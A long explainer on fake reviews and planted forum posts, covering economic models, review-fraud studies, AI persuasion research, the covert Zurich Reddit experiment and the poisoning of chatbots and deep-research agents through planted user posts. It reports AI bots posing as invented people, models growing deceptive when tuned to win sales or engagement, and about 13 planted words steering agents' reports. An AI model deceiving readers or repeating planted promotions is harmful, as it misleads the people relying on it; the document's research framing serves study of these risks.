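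When more firms compete, each plants fewer reviews on average, whether or not readers are naive. Competition cuts the profit on each sale, so a firm earns less by attracting another buyer. This effect is separate from the one that makes restraint harder in larger groups, so the two findings need not conflict. The total number of planted reviews could still rise because there are more firms.

Real readers seem to be only partly informed about manipulation. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, paid Amazon shoppers for accurate answers about fake reviews. The shoppers had reasonable beliefs about how common fake reviews were overall, but did poorly at identifying which products used them. Shoppers who know fakes are common but can't reliably tell where they are have reason to distrust every seller a little, including the honest ones.

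### What happened on hotel and shopping sites

Fake reviews are hard to count because their writers try to make them look real. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) instead compared reviews of the same hotels on two sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site. In October 2011 they collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large American cities, and checked whether the two sites' reviews differed more for hotels with a stronger motive to cheat.

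They expected small owners to cheat more, because a fake review helps only one hotel, but a scandal can hurt every hotel in the owner's group. When an executive of the Clare Inn in Ireland was found to have solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about the hotel and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

The results fit this reasoning. An independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, on a site where the average hotel had 120 reviews. A hotel next to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no neighbour within half a kilometre. These differences between types of hotel don't show the total amount of faking. TripAdvisor's users might also like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which could explain the extra positive reviews. It explains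 the neighbours' extra negative reviews less well, since travellers have little reason to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

The rating equation covers only firms that praise themselves. A hotel owner can also post fake negative reviews of a neighbouring hotel, which then loses bookings even though it has not manipulated any reviews itself.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked purchases of Amazon reviews directly, matching offers on a social network to buy them with sales rankings. According to Yasui and Yoshimoto's summary, fake reviews raised sales, and lower-quality sellers tended to use them more. That fits Mayzlin's prediction better than the case for beneficial manipulation. Gandhi and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where high-quality sellers were the ones who chose to offer rewards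 for reviews, and the market became more efficient. But those rewards were part of the site's own system, so they are a poor guide to secret purchases of reviews.

Gandhi and colleagues used the same approach to follow about 1,500 products whose sellers bought reviews through private Facebook groups. They estimated what would happen if the fakes disappeared and shoppers knew it. Fake reviews cost shoppers about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. They raised the price of the median cheating product by $0.23 and lowered the price of the median honest product by $0.06, as honest sellers cut prices to compete. Honest sellers lost profit and cheating sellers gained it, which is evidence against the idea that every firm would prefer an end to fake reviews.

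The study also separated the effects of misinformation and mistrust. To measure misinformation, it simulated a market with fake reviews where shoppers trusted every review. This harmed shoppers much more than when they were suspicious. To measure mistrust, it removed the fakes but kept shoppers suspicious. Shoppers were then slightly better off than in a fully trusting market, because sellers of good products found it harder to stand out and had to compete on price.

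Distrust can still harm readers, because the benefit comes from price cuts, and someone looking for headphone repair advice on a forum gets no price cut in return for worse information. The estimates also take each seller's decision to cheat as given, so they can't show whether the market would keep getting worse. In a newer version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) report that mistrust causes bad purchases too, although lower prices largely offset the harm. They also conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, whereas the 2024 draft found that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating them.

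An experiment found a much larger loss for shoppers. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 people in the UK choose among five equally priced products, one of them inferior, on a site resembling Amazon. Gandhi and colleagues put the loss from the resulting bad choices at 12 cents per dollar spent. Part of the gap probably comes from the experiment's design, which fixed prices and deliberately included a bad product, while the 1% estimate includes the effects of price cuts and shoppers' existing suspicion.

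The practice has continued on a large scale. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly one in five of Amazon's five-star reviews in 2023 belonged to networks with strong signs of coordinated recruitment. Among reviews from verified purchases, the figure was about one in eight, so requiring a purchase doesn't keep planted reviews out when sellers can recruit the buyers. A review in such a network isn't necessarily false, and the estimate covers recruited reviews whether a person or a language model wrote them.

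### If planting costs almost nothing

Mayzlin thought promoters couldn't automate this kind of chat, because they had to join conversations and write in their own words. Language models can now do both. The table shows what both sets of equations predict if the cost of planting falls to about 1% of its former level. The first two rows continue the star-rating example, with α starting at 0.5, and the last two continue the example with 30 honest posts.

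| Outcome | Original cost | About 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Yasui and Yoshimoto: variation in quality that readers recover | 90% | over 99% |
| Yasui and Yoshimoto: share of an average firm's sales profit spent on planting | 33% | 90% |
| Mayzlin: chance that the reader picks the better product | 80% | 54% |
| Mayzlin: total spending by the two firms | $34 | $87 |

Both models imply that firms spend more when planting gets cheaper, because the number of planted posts rises faster than the cost of each one falls. In Mayzlin's example, the two firms' combined planted posts rise from 10 to about 186, while the number of honest posts stays at 30. The worse firm's expected profit rises from $48 to $135, and the better firm's falls from $318 to $178.

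The two models give opposite results for readers. In Mayzlin's model, the reader can do little better than guessing. In the other, the reader learns almost everything, because α has risen to 9 and better firms outspend worse ones by a huge margin. But at that point, two pairs of headphones that truly differ by one star would have ratings ten stars apart, which is impossible on a five-star site. The case in which manipulation helps readers therefore stops applying to an ordinary review site well before planting reviews becomes free.

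If readers are naive, the equations stop working after an even smaller fall in cost. In the same example, a fall of about 40% makes it profitable to keep inflating a rating without limit. Real readers would presumably notice and stop being naive, but some would already have bought bad headphones by then.

A shortage of honest posts does similar damage. If the 30 honest posts in Mayzlin's example fell to 10 while the cost of planting stayed the same, the reader's chance of choosing correctly would drop from 80% to 62%. With no honest posts, the remaining posts would carry no information. The site itself can lose a lot this way even if no reader is badly deceived, because people have less reason to consult posts that no longer help them choose.

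Besides the price of text, planting carries a risk of exposure, which was the main deterrent in the hotel study. A language model doesn't reduce the damage to a hotel chain that gets caught. But a seller with a disposable name has much less to fear, so cheap text removes most of what used to hold it back. Readers usually can't tell which kind of seller they are dealing with. If planting depends more on how little a seller has to lose than on how good its product is, the extra praise acts as noise, and readers can't remove it by discounting all praise equally.

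## How do generative models change the cost, power and honesty of promotion?

AI makes the text of planted posts much cheaper, but a firm that plants posts has other costs too, so its total cost may fall less than the examples so far have assumed.

### What a planted post costs

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The experiment caused a scandal, but it also left an unusually detailed record of how a covert campaign on a forum works. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found a median length of 226 words.

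A person needs several minutes to write 226 words. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had elite debaters argue with strangers by text. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, so 226 words would take them more than six and a half minutes. That time would cost £1.33 at the £12 an hour the study paid ordinary people to do the same job, or £3.31 at the debaters' £30 an hour.

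AI developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one, and the 226-word comment is roughly 300 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it would cost 0.3 cents. Prices vary between models and have fallen quickly, by over 90% in two years according to industry reports cited in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025). The exact price hardly affects the comparison with a human writer. At ten times the assumed price, the comment would cost 3 cents, while a human writer paid only £1 an hour would cost 11p.

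Text this cheap lets a firm generate many drafts and use only the best. According to the Zurich team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), its software drafted 16 replies to each post, used a language model to compare them in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. At $10 per million tokens, 16 drafts cost about 5 cents, plus the cost of judging them. Sixteen drafts from a human writer at £1.33 each would cost over £21.

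Accounts were harder to keep, because Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. Suppose a convincing account costs $10 and posts 46 comments, about the average in the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied. The account then adds 22 cents to each comment, roughly 70 times the cost of the text. In the earlier example of 50 headphone makers, a firm would plant posts unless each one cost more than $4.60. A $10 account would therefore deter the firm only if the site caught the account after one or two comments.

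AI can do much of the work of building an account's reputation. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, by posting comments that people liked. A firm could build its own accounts this way instead of buying them from a dealer, but it would have to wait months before using them to sell anything.

Avoiding removal takes some care too. The Zurich software waited a random time between 10 minutes and three hours before replying, and skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. A researcher also read every comment before it was posted. A firm might skip this review, but a bot that praises the wrong headphones could expose the whole campaign.

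### Long chats and short comments

Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations about politics. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they would end up agreeing with it more were 81.7% higher than after a debate with a human. If a human had a 50% chance of achieving some level of agreement, GPT-4 would have about a 65% chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.3% to 161.4%. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher than with a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

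A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personal information matters little. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Tailoring the argument to the person added 0.43 points on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The small effect of tailoring suits a firm that plants posts, because it usually knows nothing about the people who will read them.

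The same study provides the best evidence on whether findings from long chats apply to short comments. Some participants read only a 200-word message from the model, about as long as a Zurich comment. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for one model and 52% more persuasive for another. The message alone therefore moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A two-sentence recommendation would probably do less, because the models' persuasiveness depended heavily on how many factual claims they made.

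Length also explains much of AI's advantage over people. In the 2026 experiments, which involved 6,923 people besides the persuaders, AI shifted opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public and 4.6 points more than the elite debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and about 50 words per message, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A single short comment by AI is therefore probably no more persuasive than one by a skilled human. For a headphone maker, AI's main advantage is that it can write hundreds of comments of that standard for a few dollars.

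The effects fade, but not immediately. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, remained after a month. In the 2026 study, people who had talked to AI were 12.9 points closer to its position at first and 1.9 points closer five to ten months later. This fading matters a lot to a political campaign that starts long before an election, but less to a headphone maker, whose customer may read a thread and order the same evening.

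These participants had agreed to take part in a study, and a typical conversation in the first of the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through a forum gives a comment far less attention. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A firm that already has a competent comment probably gains more by getting it to the top of a popular thread than by improving it.

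### The unauthorised test on Reddit

The Zurich experiment is closer to a planted post, because the readers on r/changemyview thought they were talking to ordinary people. The team randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. The first used only the post. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from their posting history. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won a delta, which users of the forum award to commenters who change their minds.

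The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that users did not later delete. The first two kinds of reply won deltas 17% and 18% of the time, so personal information again made little difference. The third won them 9% of the time, and ordinary human replies about 3%. No forum user suggested during the experiment that the accounts' comments might be AI-generated.

The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage. The 3% human rate includes hasty replies, whereas the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts and replied only to posts it was equipped to answer. The deleted posts may also have differed from the rest. The Decoder reports that the bots posted 1,783 comments in all and received 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%. That is still well above the human rate, but the total may include several comments in the same thread, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

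The bots also had an advantage over honest people because they could invent identities and experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or ethnic group, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. The personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The experiment can't show how much these inventions helped, because it didn't compare the same arguments with and without them. On a product forum, though, a recommendation would often rest entirely on the invented experience.

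The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the users in April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal.

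The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the Zurich team's study one of the worst violations of research ethics Fiesler had seen. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers must inform participants of a study's risks even when they are low. The moderators' statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also complained that the team had changed the study's design without a formal ethics review. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. That method avoids the harm but can't show how people on the forum would have responded, which the Zurich team wanted to know.

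Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then said the results would not be published after all. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The researchers gained data but damaged trust in the forum, much as a firm does when it gains sales from a planted post.

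### Steering a purchase

Evidence about political persuasion may not apply to shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue using either a search engine or an AI chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to promote, so someone choosing at random would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time.

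| How the system promoted the books | People who chose a promoted book |
|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% |

When Salvi and colleagues tested ways of promoting books, putting a book first made little difference, but persuasion by a chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a promoted one. Neither a label nor a warning had a statistically significant effect. A chatbot that hid its intentions persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep the book. After learning about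 the promotion, about 5% of them switched to the dollar.

A shopping chatbot has more control than somebody who plants a comment, because it chooses which books to show and describes all of them. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding warnings about the other books and describing them blandly. A headphone maker can plant doubts about its rivals, as some hotels apparently did in the TripAdvisor study, but it can't edit other people's comments about them. The stakes in the chatbot experiment were also low, since the book was free and there was only one shopping session. The 61.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a planted comment can do, but the experiment shows that models can influence real choices between products as well as answers to political surveys.

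### Does competition make models less honest?

If a firm asks a model for accurate praise of its headphones but keeps adjusting the model to sell more of them, the praise may become less accurate without anyone intending it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this in three simulated markets. A model wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign messages from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed it to stay truthful.

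The audience was simulated too. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different biographies. Each one read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked a winner. El and Zou used these reactions to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each member of the audience had thought. For a single product, text feedback minimises

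−log π(m\* | a) − λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here a is the product description, m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches, m\* is the winner, tᵢ is what buyer i thought, and π is the probability the model assigns to a text. The weight λ was 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither term measures whether the pitch is true, so training reinforces a false claim that wins customers in the same way as a true one.

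El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version on products, candidates and articles it hadn't seen. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. These are the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Market and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
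| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. After training, both models' election messages also contained more populist rhetoric, and their social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often. The only improvement across the five kinds of problem and two models was in Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

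The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose 6.3 points, deception rose 5.7%, and in the run where deception rose 14.0%, sales rose 5.9 points. The election figures, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, come from different models. Only the social media figures come from the same run, in which a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

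Misleading sales pitches were also rare, so the percentage increases represent few cases. Llama's 14.0% rise amounts to about three or four more misleading pitches in a test set of 1,024. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, so some of the deception may be a side effect of training rather than something the model learned because it increased sales.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The extra appeal therefore carried over to humans, but this doesn't show that humans reward false claims in particular, since few pitches contained any. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation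 didn't increase on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Unlike real buyers, the simulated ones also couldn't look up a product, return it or write an angry review. This seriously limits how well the results apply to ordinary advertising. It matters less for planted comments, because a forum reader often has only the text to judge by, and a seller using a disposable name doesn't worry much about angry reviews.

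The models were small even for 2025, but the 2025 persuasion study provides evidence from larger models and real people. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose, at each turn, the reply most likely to change the person's mind. For two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts made it more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

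However, the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that make more claims apparently get more of them wrong. A firm could in principle remove the errors and lose few sales. But it has little commercial reason to do so, because in the 2026 experiments a persuader's rate of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt they had been lied to.

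Later studies of competing AI agents explore the same idea in other settings, without repeating El and Zou's experiment. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. They learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. But in *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents already had a deception rate above 84% before any such adaptation. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive but didn't help them win.

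Strategic deception also appeared when researchers fine-tuned bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026). By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after a short run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Training aimed at honesty reduced lying. These results suggest that commercial pressure can make a model less honest, but that the outcome depends on the model and on what its owner rewards.

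Some safeguards already exist. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on it. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell or to attract engagement.

### When tricks get more expensive

Engagement farmers decide how much effort to put into good material and how much into tricks such as misleading headlines. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this choice. Several creators compete for a reader, and both quality and tricks increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The reader likes quality, dislikes tricks, and ignores anything where the tricks outweigh the quality. The platform then recommends whichever of the remaining content it expects to get the most engagement.

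A creator who wants to use more tricks has to add quality to keep the reader, so better content tends to contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues found this pattern in data from Twitter. They also prove that making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people read.

A simple version shows why. Two creators compete for a reader whose attention is worth 1. A unit of quality costs 1 and a unit of tricks costs γ. Each unit of either adds 1 to engagement, but quality adds 1 to the reader's benefit and tricks subtract 1. If γ is below 1, each creator uses as many tricks as the reader will tolerate, which is one unit for each unit of quality, so a unit of quality with its matching tricks costs 1 + γ.

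Both creators pay for their content, but only one wins the reader. In equilibrium each spends a random amount between 0 and 1, and the winner spends 2/3 on average. The average quality that the reader gets is therefore

(2/3) / (1 + γ)

| Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Tricks | Reader's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| More than 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

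As tricks get more expensive, creators have less left to spend on quality, but the reader in this example is no worse off because tricks decrease by the same amount as quality. Once tricks cost more than quality, which the original model rules out, creators stop using them and the reader starts to benefit. As with the filter in Hu's model of AI search, a weak measure may not help even when a stronger one would.

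Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform might improve quality by being more open about how it measures engagement, even though this makes the measure easier to game. That advice suits clickbait better than planted posts. Readers can see that a headline is exaggerated and stop reading, so the creator has to supply some quality as well. Readers of a planted headphone review can't see the trick, so the firm doesn't have to offer anything useful to make up for it.

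### Cheaper lemons

Generative AI also changes what quality costs compared with rubbish. Zhang and Zhang argue that it cheapens poor content more than good. They build on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell bad used cars from good ones. In their model, producers make each kind of content from AI (K) and skilled human labour (L):

Q = A[δK^ρ + (1 − δ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

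A is productivity, and δ is the weight given to AI. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily AI can replace people. Zhang and Zhang assume that σ is above 1 for poor content, so that AI mostly replaces the writer, and below 1 for good content, so that AI helps but a writer is still needed.

Suppose σ is 2 for poor content and 0.5 for good content, δ is one half for both, and AI and labour start at the same price. If the price of AI falls by 90%, poor content becomes 82% cheaper and good content 57% cheaper. If AI becomes free, so does poor content, while good content still costs a quarter of its original amount. In the full model, which includes a platform and readers who can pay to check what they read, cheaper AI increases the supply of poor content and makes society worse off.

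All this follows from the assumption about σ, which Zhang and Zhang don't measure. That assumption looks less safe for tutorials or technical answers, where better models can do more of the expert's work. In *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026), creators write with models that draw on everyone's work, so one person's effort raises the quality of what others produce. But each creator is then tempted to make less effort and rely on the rest.

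The assumption is much safer for product reviews. AI can help an honest reviewer of headphones with the writing, but the reviewer still has to wear them for a month to find out whether they hurt or break. A planted review skips that month, so AI can cut its cost to little more than that of the text and the account.

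## What are firms doing on forums, and why do chatbots raise the stakes?

A planted comment used to reach only the people who opened the thread. Now a chatbot may repeat it to people who have never visited the forum. Marketers try to reach chatbot users through answer engine optimization (AEO), also called generative engine optimization (GEO). Much of it is open and honest, as when a headphone maker rewrites its own product pages. The covert kind plants posts on sites that chatbots draw on for opinions.

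The wider audience can make posting profitable for firms that would otherwise hold back. In the earlier example with only four headphone makers, a planted post left its firm 50 cents worse off, so nobody posted. If chatbots bring in another $3 per post and the damage stays the same, the firm gains $2.50 from the post, while the four firms together still lose $12.50 from it.

### From post to answer

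*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that AI search engines rewrite each question, such as "What are the best headphones under $100?", into several new searches and rank pages by how well they match those searches in meaning. The engines cite mostly from the top of their own ranking, which differs from Google's or Bing's. A language model reads extracts or whole pages and writes an answer with a few links. A planted comment affects the answer only if the search returns its page, the model reads the comment, and the answer mentions the brand.

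Forum posts can also reach a model through its training. Reddit licenses its conversations to OpenAI and to Google, which reportedly pays about $60 million a year, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). Training is a slower route than search, and most of the evidence is about search.

In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to ten Chinese and Western AI search tools and collected 17,211 citations (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). Reddit was the most cited site in both Google's AI search and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Of each tool's ten most cited sites, an average of 8.2 let ordinary users publish, though not every cited page on them was user-written. When the team tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites, 15 had only low or medium barriers to both. Reddit was one of the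 harder sites because many of its forums require karma and their moderators readily delete posts. That helps explain why firms buy accounts that already have a history.

A forum reader who doubts a recommendation can look through the account's other posts and read the replies, but someone who gets the same recommendation from a chatbot sees a sentence and perhaps a link. Votes may also matter more. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that Reddit's own AI search favoured formal, highly upvoted comments, while the language of personal experience appeared less often. If other tools do the same, a firm that buys votes makes its comment more prominent on the forum and more likely to appear in chatbot answers, while someone who describes a month of wearing the headphones is at a disadvantage.

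### The ban on r/Biohackers

r/Biohackers is a Reddit forum about supplements, experimental drugs and living longer. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, and confined both subjects to weekly threads. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some are approved medicines, but many of those that people discuss on the forum have never had a formal human trial.

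"Companies are using us for AEO," the moderators wrote in the announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. They also gave two other reasons for the ban, a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use on the forum.

One moderator told 404 Media that ordinary brand recommendations in the comments had always existed and were tolerable. Staged threads worried the moderators more. In these, someone asks a broad question that everybody has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves its hype. Members answer in good faith and the thread becomes popular, which makes AI tools more likely to use it. An agency's accounts then work a brand into the conversation, so the members' honest replies help the advertisement reach the chatbot.

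The accounts often have long histories of unrelated posts, and some belong to real people that brands pay. TechSpot also quoted a moderator who described detection as mostly "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent members. Banning the whole subject avoids judging each account, but it stops honest members from starting a thread about a peptide that harmed them. It also doesn't affect older threads that AI tools have already collected.

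After the story appeared, a moderator sent the reporters an example. Someone had asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from a peptide-tracking app. Once the thread had comments, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, the moderator believes that the app's creators started the thread and used bots for some of the comments. That may well be right, but a satisfied customer could have posted the same link. The ban and the moderators' reasons for it are on record, but who was behind the suspicious posts is an inference.

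### Posts for sale

Companies openly advertise the kind of service the moderators describe. In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described ReplyGuy, which called itself "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit". The goal then was to appear in Google's results. RedRover, a newer firm, offers "an army of agents" that write blog articles and Reddit posts for both search engines and chatbots.

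In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh recorded what such services offered in September 2026. REDCmts charged $9.99 for one Reddit comment and $699.99 for a hundred, and said it posted them from "real, aged accounts". Soar said it prepared its accounts for weeks before using them to mention a brand. Bazzly advertised automatic replies to every post that seems to come from someone shopping.

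Even the bulk price of $7 per comment is about 30 times the estimated cost of the text and account, which is roughly 22 cents based on the Zurich experiment. Some of the difference presumably pays for comments that moderators delete, and some is profit. The $7 price is also more than the $5 a comment earns in the headphone example, so a firm that buys one must expect a larger return, which chatbots could provide. But a price list doesn't show how many comments the seller has sold or how long they stayed up.

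OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, built four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment. In its own account, *Reddit GEO in 2026*, Tousseyn (2026) admits that the company "injected the engagement". By its count, the communities had 240 posts, 1,485 subscribers and 474 citations in AI answers, or about two per post. Reddit then removed all four communities for content manipulation.

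In China, the state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated a more automated product on its consumer-rights programme in March 2026. At CCTV's request, an industry insider promoted the Apollo-9, a smartwatch that didn't exist, with software bought openly on a shopping site. The software, called Liqing, published expert reviews, rankings and user feedback in bulk, according to TechRepublic's *China Probe*. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that little more than ten fake articles got two AI models to rank the watch highly. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that one popular chatbot recommended it within hours, and several did three days later. The demonstration doesn't show how many firms use the software.

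Liu and colleagues invented a research topic and paid a Chinese vendor $14 to publicise it. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts (about $1.08 each) on five sites, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented details. This was a single purchase, but it is the clearest case because the researchers knew who had paid for the posts and could trace them to a chatbot's answer.

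### How little text it takes

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open AI systems that run many searches and write a report with sources. They asked the systems 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and dating apps. User-written pages made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the URLs the systems retrieved, and Reddit supplied 53.7% to 70.7% of those pages.

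The researchers chose topics on which people value other people's advice, so these shares don't describe all searches. Commercial products also differ widely in how often they cite user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those cited by OpenAI's Deep Research.

In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each open system retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. One comment on such a page could therefore influence the answers many people get, even if the firm that posted it can't predict how they will word their questions.

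To test this without misleading anyone, Zhang and colleagues intercepted search results on their way to the AI system and added about 13 words praising an invented product or service. The chance that the fake appears in the report is

P(mention) = P(retrieval) × P(mention | retrieval)

where retrieval means that the system fetched the altered page. The table shows the results of altering one page per topic. In the last row, the team asked 460 questions based on posts in supplement forums and promoted an invented compound.

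| System and questions | Retrieved the page | Mentioned the fake if retrieved | Mentioned the fake overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, 11 topics | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM, 11 topics | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink, 11 topics | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM, supplements | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

The supplement questions were more varied, so the altered page came up less often. When it did, the system was almost as likely as before to mention the fake.

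The test gave the planted words an advantage by placing them in the short extract that a search engine shows for each page, whereas a real search engine might pick a different part of the thread. But the researchers also tried adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, which made the planted text at most 4% of what the systems read. The systems still mentioned the fake in 30% to 53% of the cases where they retrieved an altered page. More serious limitations are that all three systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and that no moderator had a chance to delete the comment.

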